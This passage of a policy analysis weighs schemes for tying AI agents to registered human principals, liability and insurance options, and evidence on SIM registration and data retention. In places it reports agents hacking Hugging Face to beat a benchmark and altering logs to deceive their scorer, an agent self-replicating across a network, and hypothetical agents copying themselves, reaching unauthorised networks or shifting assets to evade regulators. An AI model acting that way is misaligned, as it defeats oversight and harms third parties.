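This would help the camera seller more than any rule that only put a name in a register. If the marketplace had let Marlow trade without checking its credentials, she might be able to recover her £1,400 from the marketplace. However, the marketplace would first have to know that Marlow was an AI agent. Humans are exempt, so an agent could evade the check by posing as one, as Marlow was already doing with a human-sounding name and a normal account. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to ask every user to prove that they are either human or a registered agent, which would burden people who have never used an agent. A lighter version of the mandate, limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, would affect fewer of them.

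### Registration as a benefit

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal relies more on reward than on prohibition. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026), his article *Agents, Inc.* sets out three tiers of registration modelled on corporate law. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, data access, degree of autonomy and responsible deployer, and gives the deployer certain legal protections in return. Full registration also requires the deployer to post a surety bond, which can be used to pay people with valid claims, and to accept a set procedure for disputes.

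Insurers, courts and trading partners could consult the record. An unregistered agent would lack the protections, which would matter to a company worried about lawsuits but very little to a fraudster who never intends to appear in court. The record would also name the responsible deployer only at the second tier, so an agent with basic registration might have an identifier but no named deployer. The bond would help a victim most, because it could pay her even if nobody could find the person behind the agent, but Marlow's owner probably would not have posted one.

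Blycha and colleagues want AI agents to be registered before they can do business, as companies are, and as vehicles are before they can use public roads. Every agent engaged in consequential activity would have an entry linking it to an identified legal person, ideally from the moment it is created. The public entry would omit that person's name. If an agent had no valid entry, businesses would refuse to sell it computing power, provide it with data or buy its work.

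They concede that a registry cannot stop an agent from breaking into a computer and copying itself there. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. But the registry could make such copies less useful by cutting them off from anyone who checks it. The scheme therefore depends on how many businesses take part. If most marketplaces refuse unregistered agents but a few large ones accept them, the agents can still trade there.

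### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, want to test a new legal entity called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would administer the trial, while John Nay founded the company Norm Ai. An AI agent would run an AIC's daily affairs, and the AIC could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that each AIC would have a single owner, called a member, which could be a human or a corporation.

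The draft bill of 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is stricter about who could take part in the trial. Applicants would have to be organisations formed under Delaware law, not individuals. The applicant would become the AIC's only member, and would have to show that both it and the AIC have enough capital and swear that it can shut the agent down.

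Each application must name an individual to deal with the state on the applicant's behalf, and must disclose convictions and court judgments against that person and other key staff. The application rules do not require this contact to own the company or instruct the agent, so a firm could name a junior employee who has never used the agent. The rules also do not expressly require the applicant to identify its owners, though the committee in charge of the trial may ask for more information. The state would therefore know which company was behind an AIC, but not necessarily who controlled that company.

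The applicant must let officials audit all relevant records, and the definition of a record includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. If Ruth's agent belonged to an AIC, its records would include the chat in which she asked for Saturday. Members of the committee would have to keep what they saw confidential.

The draft protects people like the camera seller less well. The committee must satisfy itself that a "counterparty" has protection if a test fails, but the draft defines that term to cover only organisations, so a woman selling a lens in her own name would not count. The applicant would still have to describe the risks to the general public.

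An AIC would make attribution easier while limiting what the owner has to pay. Spotlight Delaware quotes the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, comparing it to a limited liability company, whose owners are not automatically liable for its debts. A victim would know whom to sue but might recover no more than the AIC had. The capital requirement should make more money available for such claims, and the draft says applicants remain open to claims for their own acts and subject to criminal and consumer protection law.

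The trial would be voluntary. Businesses could keep using agents without an AIC, and the trial would offer participants a separate legal entity and exemptions from some state rules. The legislature will not consider the proposal before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware, and the trial would last 30 months.

### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, contains the only registration duty among these schemes that a legislature has passed. It applies to providers of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's third annex, such as systems for hiring and judging creditworthiness. Blycha and colleagues explain that a provider must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. A provider must register even if it has concluded that a listed system is not high-risk. Most of the database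 is public, with restrictions for areas such as policing.

This registers a product and its supplier. A bank's customer could find out who made the software that assesses loans, but the entry would not show which bank employee used it on a particular day or link any decision to the register. The equivalent for phones would be a register of handset manufacturers, which would not help anyone trace a call. Shopping and messaging agents usually fall outside the list, and Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably do.

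The table sets the schemes beside the usual form of SIM registration.

| Scheme | Who must register | Identity on record | Who can see it | What is off limits without registration | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM registration, usual form | Buyer of a prepaid card | The buyer | Operator; authorities on request | Using the mobile network | Yes, in most countries |
| China's Opinions and GB/Z 185 | Nobody in general; filing possible in sensitive sectors | Developer, if officials build the platform | Not settled | Nothing in general | Policy and guidance only |
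| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Providers, including people who run their own agent | Provider; no required check of the user | Register: not stated; action records: the user | The agent interface of large platforms | No; in Senate committee in July 2026 |
| Arbel and colleagues | Companies through which AI agents act | Human owner | Other party sees the company; investigators can reach the owner | Economically significant actions | No; academic proposal |
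| Werbach's tiers | Deployers who want the benefits | Responsible deployer, from the second tier | Insurers, courts, trading partners | Legal protections | No; academic proposal |
| Delaware draft | Organisations that want to test an AIC | Applicant and a named contact | State officials, in confidence | Operating as an AIC | No; legislature may consider it in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of listed high-risk systems | Provider | Mostly public | Sale or use of the system in the EU | Enacted; duties start in stages |

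## Whether accountability needs a named principal

The first premise of the case for compulsory binding is that accountability for agents requires a named principal. It fits Marlow well, because the camera seller has lost £1,400 and lacks only the name of the man in Bristol. But in other cases the victim is hardly better off even though everyone knows whose agent did the damage. Some ways of compensating victims also don't require the user's name.

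### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to beat a benchmark test of their abilities, which included many impossible tasks. OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and California sued the company on 16 November. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

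That identified the defendant but settled little else. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The court will have to decide what precautions a company owes to strangers while it is still testing a model, and whether OpenAI took them. It could not determine either from a credential on each of the 700 agents.

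A credential might have mattered if OpenAI had kept quiet, though an agent that is breaking into a computer has no reason to show one. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter the logs of their work to deceive the program that scored them. Records that an agent can alter are poor evidence even when its owner is known, so someone else needs to keep a copy.

Some lawmakers have since focused on assigning liability rather than on naming a principal. Senators Hawley and Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack other people's systems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a renewed debate in Europe about who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale, and about the gaps left when the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

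### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue more generally that a name is not enough. They distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which tells one AI agent from another. They define an agent as whatever pursues a single, fairly stable set of goals, which could be one running copy of a model, a thousand copies working together, or a mixture of models from different companies. An instance ID identifies one running copy regardless of its goals, so it doesn't supply thick identity.

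They argue that thin identity falls short partly because a principal may be dead, abroad, penniless or hard to find. Their main reason is that people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, and even a careful principal will miss things. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law can hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee could have prevented the murders simply by not committing them.

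So they want legal penalties to apply to the AI itself. This doesn't require an AI to feel fear or shame, only to pursue a goal and change course when a penalty would get in the way. But the penalty has to apply to the right AI, which they illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing Anna alone still fails, because Betty can succeed and satisfy them both. A court dealing with two copies of a model would first have to know whether the copies are indifferent to each other or satisfied when either one succeeds.

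The A-corp they propose, a registered company that humans own and AIs run, is meant to make this unnecessary. The ownership record supplies thin identity, and money is supposed to supply thick identity. An AI needs computing power to do anything, and the company would own the computing power and the funds to buy more. The AI manager holds a master key that can commit the company to any lawful transaction, and it can issue limited keys to other AIs. If it gives too much power to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend everything, and the spending will legally count as the company's own decision. Managers therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money, and the survivors should behave like single agents that a fine can deter.

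The argument is ingenious, but it depends on a market that doesn't exist yet. Selection takes time, and badly run companies may hurt people before they fail. Competition also removes companies that lose money, which are not necessarily the ones that break the law, so a company that defrauded people without getting caught would do well.

Another difficulty, which Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human owner may not want an AI to spend company money on the AI's own goals, and might take all the assets out as dividends. They argue that the owner of a profitable company might rationally offer its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they like. Without such a salary, an AI whose goals differ from the company's has little to lose from a fine.

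### Four hard cases

Suppose the man in Bristol is telling the truth, and Marlow agreed a purchase and forged a payment when he had asked it to compare prices. Blycha and colleagues think that principals will struggle to argue that such acts were unforeseeable. In the negligence law they discuss, a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens, and published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions. Blaming the software is unlikely to work either. They cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, goes further. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

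Even without that defence, a negligence claim against the man may fail if he took every sensible precaution, although everyone knows his name. The seller would be better off with an A-corp, which could not disown an action that carried its signature, whereas an ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job. The seller could then recover the money from the A-corp's assets without proving that its owner did anything wrong.

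Naming an agent's principal helps least when an outsider has misled the agent, because the name identifies the principal rather than the outsider. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. In one version of the story, a stranger had bypassed one model's safeguards, used it to start fifteen more agents, and set a trap that the assistant fell into.

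Even perfect binding of the assistant to its principal would lead investigators to the householder, who only tapped "Yes". They need the stranger's name, but the stranger has good reason to use agents without credentials. The A-corp's signatures may not help much either, because an agent can log in to a router with its default password without signing anything. Investigators might still trace the company that paid for the agent's computing power. The householder's best protection is a trustworthy record of who gave the assistant each instruction.

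The same story can involve several principals even if nobody in it means harm. One agent belongs to the householder, another to a network-mapping service and a third to a subcontractor, and each does part of the work. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for reusable identity checks, describes how to record a similar case involving a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold assets and act automatically. The record would link the program to everyone who controls it, and they would answer for it where the governing law allows.

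Such a record identifies everyone involved but doesn't settle how much each should pay. Courts in many countries can let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then recover the others' shares from them. That works well if one of them has money, but the victim must first show that they are wrongdoers. Each owner may be able to argue that what its own agent did was harmless, and that the damage came from the combination. A rule could avoid this problem by making one party pay regardless of fault. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that this party could be whoever is responsible for the agent that coordinates the swarm.

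Finally, suppose Marlow belonged to a registered company with only £12 in the bank. The seller could easily identify the company and win in court, but she would collect only £12. Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability by default, partly to encourage registration, so their owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and make an owner pay personally, for instance if the company was badly undercapitalised or disguised a fraud. The man in Bristol would probably be liable on those grounds, but pursuing him would take more litigation, and the legal costs could easily exceed the price of the lens. A capital requirement, like the one in Delaware's draft, would help the seller more than additional information in the register.

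### Companies that copy themselves

An empty company is more worrying if software can create new ones on demand. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an earlier warning that in some jurisdictions a legal entity takes as little as an hour and seventy dollars to form. If copies of an AI-run entity existed in three jurisdictions, a court order against one would not affect the others.

In December 2026 Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute developed the argument further. They call companies run by AI "M-corps" (machine corporations). In the scenario that Markovic reports, thousands of them are registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits companies governed by software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, there is no human to imprison, and the group files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulators'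 reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them.

A fine deters a company much less if the company has moved its assets elsewhere, as some invented figures show. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company $1 million, that regulators catch one offender in five, and that the fine is $10 million. The average fine per offence is then $2 million, so a company that cares only about money will obey. If the company has moved all but $100,000 to its sister companies, it can pay no more than that when caught. The average falls to $20,000, and breaking the rule becomes very profitable. Human-run companies can move their assets too, but their managers also risk prison.

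*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) partly answers this by pointing out that governments can dissolve the companies they create, which is more practical than trying to delete every copy of a program. But the Marshall Islands would have to dissolve a Marshall Islands company, and an American court could mostly only keep it out of the American market. Arbel and colleagues rely on that kind of pressure, arguing that even an AI-run company registered abroad would want access to American customers and computing power. They also doubt that AIs would create companies without limit, because each one costs money to register and capitalise, and they note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But unlike AT&T, someone planning a single fraud doesn't need customers to come back, and seventy dollars is a small expense beside a £1,400 lens.

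Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human, as a corporate equivalent of nominee registrants. They also suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks. This may be more useful against asset-shifting, because it acts on the money before it is moved.

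### Paying victims without naming the user

The law could instead hold developers liable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims could sue developers directly within six years of discovering the injury. The bill would also void contracts that make someone else cover the developer's liability, so developers could not use their terms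 of service to shift it to customers.

Holding developers liable is attractive because they are usually easier to find than users and often have more money. They can also fix a fault for everyone who uses the model through their service. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would push developers to make models safe before release.

But a developer has much less control over what people ask for. If the man in Bristol told Marlow to cheat, he intended the fraud, and a rule about unintended actions might not cover it. If the developer had to pay anyway, it would pass the cost on to honest customers, and the man would keep the lens. The seller would also need to know which model Marlow ran on, and Marlow's own claim would be weak evidence. In the story about the home network, an agent calling itself Claude appears in the logs, and nobody can establish who was running it.

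Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make this harder. The developer cannot monitor the copies or switch them off, and somebody may have removed their safeguards. A law that makes developers liable for harm done with these copies may discourage them from releasing open-weight models at all, but exempting developers would give fraudsters a good reason to use such models.

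The firm that deploys an agent can watch an account for suspicious behaviour and close it, and a victim who could sue that firm wouldn't need the customer's name. Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability for deployers would hold back the use of agents unless deployers had a practical way to manage the risk and insure against it. A deployer that kept paying for its customers' frauds would probably start checking their passports, so deployer liability could still lead to identity checks. Someone who runs an agent on his own laptop is also its deployer, so a victim would still have to find him.

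Compulsory insurance would deal better with people and companies that cannot pay. Britain requires drivers to have insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by drivers who cannot be traced. A similar rule could require deployers of agents to buy cover, and a common fund could pay when an agent had no policy. The seller would deal with an insurer or the fund and might never learn who owned Marlow. Insurers could charge more for agents with a poor record or insist on spending limits.

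Car insurers have decades of accident records, though, and a crash in one place doesn't make a crash elsewhere more likely. By contrast, a fault in a popular AI model could produce thousands of claims in a day. Insurers also generally refuse to cover a policyholder's deliberate wrongdoing, so the common fund would have to cover fraud. The fund would also need to guard against false claims, since anyone can say that an untraceable agent stole from them.

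A bond can work without a name. The marketplace could require every agent to deposit £2,000 before it trades, and pay the seller £1,400 from the deposit once she proved the forgery. Unlike insurance, this costs the fraudster his own money. But some victims never complain, which weakens the deterrent. If only half complain, the marketplace would have to confiscate more than £2,800 for each proven fraud to make a £1,400 theft unprofitable on average. It would also need to limit the total value of an agent's unfinished deals, or Marlow could cheat ten sellers in an afternoon for £14,000 and forfeit only £2,000.

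Larger deposits would exclude many honest people, and someone would still have to judge disputes such as Ruth's over her Friday tickets. The scheme also works only where an agent needs permission to take part, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Agents that nobody owns

Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, describes a hypothetical agent called Lucy that has opened a crypto wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented an agent like this, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. Lucy has no principal, so binding could at most identify the person who first started it. That person might be a teenager with a laptop and no money.

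The alternatives are not much better. A developer might be liable if investigators could identify the model. Insurance would have no policyholder, though a common fund could still pay victims. A bond works best, because Lucy could post one from its own wallet and forfeit it like anyone else, at least in a marketplace that required one.

Arbel and colleagues expect unregistered agents to struggle to buy computing power, because suppliers would rather deal with a company they can sue. That seems doubtful if Lucy pays for its server in advance. The supplier then has little reason to sue anyone, and would turn Lucy away only if the law required it to check its customers. A hosting firm that learns what Lucy is doing can switch off the server without finding an owner. This won't repay anyone Lucy has robbed, though, and copies of Lucy may be running elsewhere.

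### Which harms a missing name explains

Someone like Marlow's owner gets away with it because no one can name him. He acted deliberately, still has the lens or the money from it, and is within a court's jurisdiction. Insurance might repay the seller, but he could still open another account the next day. With his name, the police could charge him and the marketplace could ban him rather than just his latest agent.

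A missing name doesn't explain the difficulty in the Hugging Face case, where the argument is about how much care OpenAI owed. It also doesn't explain why a victim can recover nothing from a company with no assets, or from a careful owner whose agent did something no reasonable precaution would have stopped. If a third party misled the victim's own assistant, the missing name is the third party's, and registering the assistant does not reveal it.

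Accountability does not always require a named principal. Compensation requires someone who can be made to pay, such as a developer, a marketplace or an insurance fund, but punishing a deliberate wrongdoer requires finding that person. The case for tying every agent to a verified principal is therefore strongest for deliberate wrongdoers, who also have the most reason to register under somebody else's name.

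## Whether SIM registration reduced fraud and other crime

The second premise is that people who can be identified do less harm, or are held accountable for it more often. If so, Marlow's owner might have left the camera seller alone if he had known his name was on file. Governments have made this claim for SIM registration for about twenty years, and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, has disputed it for more than ten. *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (GSMA, 2013) states that there is no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime, or that countries without it face a greater risk of crime or terrorism. GSMA repeated the first point in 2016. Its policy guidance includes that point alongside the "industry position" that governments should not make registration compulsory.

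### What the GSMA's statement rests on

The 2013 paper draws on case studies and press reports from countries with registration rules. Its main official source is a policy assessment from Mexico. It also cites a paper on registration in Africa and a 2006 survey of the rules in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states. This evidence does not include a statistical comparison of crime in countries with and without registration rules.

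The GSMA also has an interest in the answer. It represents nearly 800 operators, who have to buy fingerprint readers and train shop staff when a government tightens the rules. They also lose customers who fail to register. However, operators can sell mobile money and other services to customers whose identity they know, and the GSMA favours voluntary registration.

Writers outside the industry have reached a similar view. In the law article *Missed Connections*, Krishnakumar calls the evidence for the benefits of registration "largely anecdotal". ENACT (2020), a programme on organised crime in Africa, found no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime or helps the police. But these critics are not all independent of the GSMA, since R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, and Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* both cite its work.

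Some critics also treat a lack of evidence as proof that the policy fails. Statewatch concludes that registration "has no direct effect" on crime, and the GSMA's 2013 paper first reports no evidence of a link, then refers to "the absence of a link".

Registration could reduce fraud without producing a detectable change in the crime figures. Suppose a country records about 10,000 phone scams a year, and the number normally moves up or down by 15 per cent for unknown reasons. A law that prevented one scam in ten would bring the count down to about 9,000, which is within the normal range. The figures would provide no evidence that the law worked, even though it had spared a thousand people. To show that registration has no effect, a study would have to be precise enough to rule out any worthwhile reduction, and the GSMA's case studies are not.

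### Mexico's register of 2009

Critics often cite Mexico because its legislators repealed the policy. According to the GSMA's 2013 paper, the Senate's reasons for repeal included a 40 per cent rise in extortion calls recorded each day and an 8 per cent rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. R3D says both increases happened while the register was in operation.

The dates make this weaker evidence against registration than it seems. The law appeared in February 2009, but people had until 10 April 2010 to register, according to Universidad de Guadalajara's *Difícil frenar la delincuencia con el registro de celulares*. The register was therefore only somewhat fuller in the second year of the comparison than in the first, when it was still filling up. *El gran hermano, riesgos de seguridad en la iniciativa de la Ley*, a 2025 presentation by the Mexican crime observatory Observatorio Nacional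 Ciudadano, says that only about 20 million lines were ever registered.

Senado de la República's *Dictamen en sentido positivo de las Comisiones Unidas de Comunicaciones y Transportes* (2021) reproduces the lower house's account of what went wrong with the first register. According to this account, the law did not provide for validating the information that users gave or require operators to confirm it. The authority that held the register only stored it, and the government did not use it in any security strategy. The legislators were promoting a second register at the time, so they had a reason to blame the first one's design rather than the idea of registration. But they also recorded that experts at a forum in November 2020 had found no clear evidence that a register reduces extortion.

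The crime figures are also hard to interpret because most victims of extortion never go to the authorities. Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano compares a household survey's estimate of about 6 million extortions in 2012 with 11,854 official complaints for 2011 and 2012 combined. Even if every complaint dated from 2012, there would have been about 500 extortions for each one. A 40 per cent rise in recorded calls could therefore occur because criminals are making more calls or because a slightly larger share of victims is reporting them.

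Surveys avoid some of this by asking a sample of people whether they have been victims. Surveys by INEGI, the national statistics office, suggest a different conclusion from the Senate's. According to INEGI (2015), 36.0 per cent of households had at least one victim of crime in 2010 and 30.4 per cent in 2011, the last full year of the register. A data protection authority ordered the register's deletion in March 2012. The share rose to 32.4 per cent that year and 33.9 per cent in 2013. Extortion also rose after the repeal. Justice in Mexico, a research project, reports that the survey's extortion rate was 29 per cent higher in 2013 than in 2012, and that 94 per cent of those extortions were by phone.

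These figures do not show that the register worked or that Mexico was foolish to delete it, and using them to argue so would be no better than the Senate's argument. The household figure covers every kind of crime, including pickpocketing and burglary, which have little to do with anonymous SIM cards. Other policies changed too. According to the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2011), the repeal bill, which the Senate approved in April 2011, also let prosecutors obtain a phone's location in real time when investigating extortion or kidnapping, and required prisons to block phone signals. Prisoners make many of Mexico's extortion calls, so signal blocking alone could have changed the numbers.

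Both arguments compare crime before and after the law and assume that the law caused the whole difference. Measuring its effect would require knowing how much crime there would have been without it, and Mexico's own totals don't contain that information.

### The Philippine police count

The most favourable figures come from the Philippines. Its president signed a registration law in 2022, and operators deactivated unregistered cards in mid-2023. In January 2024 the police force's cybercrime unit said cases had fallen by 42.9 per cent, which its director called "a direct outcome of the deactivation process". According to Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024), the unit recorded 14,893 cases from January to July 2023 and 6,385 from August to December.

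The percentage the police announced is wrong. The second number is 42.9 per cent of the first, so the total fell by 57.1 per cent. But the first period lasted seven months and the second only five. The monthly average fell from about 2,128 cases to 1,277, or by 40 per cent, which happens to be close to the announced figure.

Registration may well have caused some of this big drop, since a scammer using hundreds of anonymous cards would suffer if most of them stopped working on the same day. But people were already registering between January and July, so that period does not show what happened before the law. Without monthly figures, it is also impossible to tell whether cases were already falling by June. Some people cheated in December may not yet have reported it to the police when the unit published its count in January.

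The count also covers only cases that reached one police unit. If scammers switched from text messages to internet chat apps, the unit might record fewer cases for a while because victims reported them elsewhere, such as to the app or their bank. Inquirer's *PNP* put the number of mobile users at about 120 million, 95 per cent of them on prepaid cards. The law covered contract customers too, so there was no obvious group of Filipinos to use as a comparison. A similar country that introduced no new rule in 2023 would be a better comparison. If its scam reports also fell by 40 per cent, there would be little reason to credit the Philippine law for the drop.

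### Pakistan, Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania

Pakistan's fingerprint drive of early 2015 was one of the strictest SIM registration efforts, and deaths from terrorism fell steeply in the following years. But the government had ordered the drive after the massacre at a Peshawar school in December 2014, and it also responded by resuming executions and setting up military courts. Meanwhile, the army continued an offensive in North Waziristan begun in June 2014. Any of these measures could have reduced the violence, and the fingerprint checks may have helped the others by making militants easier to trace.

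Terrorism in Pakistan increased again after the Taliban took power in neighbouring Afghanistan in 2021, although the fingerprint rule was still in force. Hardly anyone would blame the SIM registry for the increase, so it would be inconsistent to give the registry all the credit for the earlier fall.

The timing of Pakistan's drive also shows why it is hard to judge whether SIM registration laws work. Governments tend to pass them when crime or terrorism is unusually bad. Some of these peaks would have subsided anyway, which makes the law look effective. But if the problem is still growing when the law takes effect, the law will look useless even if it slows the growth.

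In December 2020 Nigeria ordered operators to link every SIM card to its user's national identity number, to make up for unverified names in the older registry. From April 2022, operators barred outgoing calls from unlinked lines. Armed gangs went on kidnapping people for ransom on a large scale, so linking did not end the problem, though it may have made kidnapping somewhat less common than it would otherwise have been. The gangs were expanding in the north-west for reasons unrelated to phones, and in 2021 the authorities shut down mobile networks across Zamfara state, which would have affected ransom calls much more than a registry would. Kidnappers also often call the family from the victim's own phone, in which case even a perfect registry would identify only the victim.

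Rare events such as terrorist attacks are a poor test of a registration law because a single large attack can determine a whole year's death toll. Kenya cut off unregistered lines at the start of 2013, and that September the militant group al-Shabaab attacked the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. Comparing terrorism deaths in 2012 and 2013 would make registration look harmful, even though Kenyan troops had already been fighting al-Shabaab in Somalia since 2011. Phone fraud would be a better test because it is much more common, provided that victims report it consistently.

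Tanzanian officials mostly made predictions about registration's effects. The Institute for Security Studies' *More questions than answers* quotes President John Magufuli saying in December 2019 that biometric registration "will help to address fraud incidents involving mobile phones". The phone regulator and the police have continued to insist that registration works, according to *Crime*, a report in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. At the launch of the pilot project, a ministry representative said that criminals were exploiting loopholes in the existing "analogue" registration. Tanzania was therefore replacing a weak registry with a fingerprint check. Even a reliably measured fall in fraud after 2020 would show only the added effect of the fingerprint check, and could not be compared with the effect of a first registration law elsewhere.

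### The study of European data retention

Researchers have come closer to a controlled test with a related policy, laws that require phone and internet companies to keep communications data for investigators. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) found that crime fell after countries introduced such laws and rose after they cancelled them.

A European directive of 2006 required member states to make companies keep this data for between six months and two years. Italy had had a scheme since 2003, Spain and Denmark introduced theirs in 2007, Austria in 2012 and Belgium in 2013. Courts struck down several of the laws on privacy grounds, including Germany's in 2010, and the European Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in 2014, but some countries kept their laws. This variation in timing was useful to researchers because the dates depended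 more on national politics and judges' views of privacy than on crime rates.

Maennig and Wilhelm collected crime figures from 147 regions in 12 countries between 2000 and 2019, though not every region had data for every year. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in regions without a law from the change in regions with one:

effect = (change in crime where the law began) − (change over the same years where no law had begun)

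If crime fell by 12 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of about 8 percentage points. The study measures crime in logarithms, so small differences are approximately percentage differences. It also adjusts for regional income, unemployment, education, population density, the share of young adults and each region's existing trend.

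The method works only if crime in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the laws. To test this, the researchers checked whether crime was already diverging before the laws began. They found no sign of divergence in total crime or property crime. Violent crime had already diverged, so they did not interpret the result for violent crime.

The table shows the estimated effect on total crime, in per cent. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

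| Years after the change | Law introduced, newer method | Law introduced, standard method | Law cancelled, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +2.0* |
| 1 | −4.9* | +1.7 | +4.1* |
| 2 | −8.3* | +1.4* | +4.3* |
| 3 | −9.7* | +0.9 | +3.8 |

The delay is plausible if criminals learn about a law mainly when the police catch them or people they know. Crime rose after laws were cancelled, which makes it less likely that the fall after laws began was a coincidence. Property crime was about 8 per cent lower two years after a law began, although the estimates for the other years were not significant. It was 8 to 10 per cent higher from the year after a cancellation onwards.

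In the third column, the standard method suggests that data retention slightly increased crime. Maennig and Wilhelm reject that result for a good reason. When places adopt a law at different times, the standard method partly compares new adopters with places that already have the law. If the law's effect is still growing in the early adopters, crime keeps falling there, which makes the law look less effective in the late adopters. Almost half of the individual effects entered the standard calculation with a negative weight, so a real reduction could appear as an increase. The newer method compares adopters only with places that don't have the law yet. The conclusion still depends heavily on the choice of method.

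The results are also less certain than their reported statistical significance implies. The study calculates its margins of error as if regions were independent, but each law covered a whole country. If a national police force changed how it recorded theft, the figures for all its regions would change at once. There were only 12 countries, and by the third year the estimate relied on fewer than half as many observations as at the start. Without the adjustment for regional trends, the fall after one year shrinks to a statistically insignificant 1.3 per cent, and the fall after three years to 5.9 per cent. One of the checks in the appendix also appears to contain a copying error, because its estimates and margins of error are identical to those of another analysis with a much larger sample.

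The study has little evidence on fraud, the crime most relevant to Marlow. It has enough fraud data to assess only the cancellation of registration laws, after which it finds increases of up to about a third. But fraud was already following a different trend in those countries before the cancellations, so the increase may have had another cause. The study had too little data on cybercrime to analyse it.

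The data retention directive also differed from SIM registration. It covered traffic and location data, such as which number called which, when, and from roughly where, but did not require people to show identification when buying a prepaid card. The GSMA's 2013 paper lists Germany among the countries that had required registration since 2003, so Germans had to register both before and after the court cancelled data retention in 2010. A change in SIM registration therefore can't explain any change in German crime at that point.

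The study therefore supports the broader idea that some people commit fewer crimes when the police can more easily trace what happened. Registering names is only one way to make tracing easier. The police can also use call records to find the owner of an unregistered phone, through the people he rings and the places where he sleeps. In Ruth's purchase of concert tickets, the equivalent would be requiring the three firms to keep their logs, rather than requiring Ruth to show her driving licence.

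### Whether registration helps to solve crimes

Police often make the more modest claim that registration gives them a name to start an investigation with. Manila Bulletin reported that before the Philippine law, investigators regularly failed to solve phone and online crimes because they could not trace the phones' owners. Registration could help investigators in this way without lowering the crime totals.

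Suppose 10,000 people fall for phone scams each year and the police solve 200 of the cases. With a registry, they solve 300, a 50 per cent improvement that gives another hundred victims some hope of getting their money back. But a fraudster's chance of being caught has risen only from 2 to 3 per cent, which may be too little to deter many of them. The number of victims might stay at 10,000, and the number of reported scams might even rise if victims who used to think reporting was pointless began to do it.

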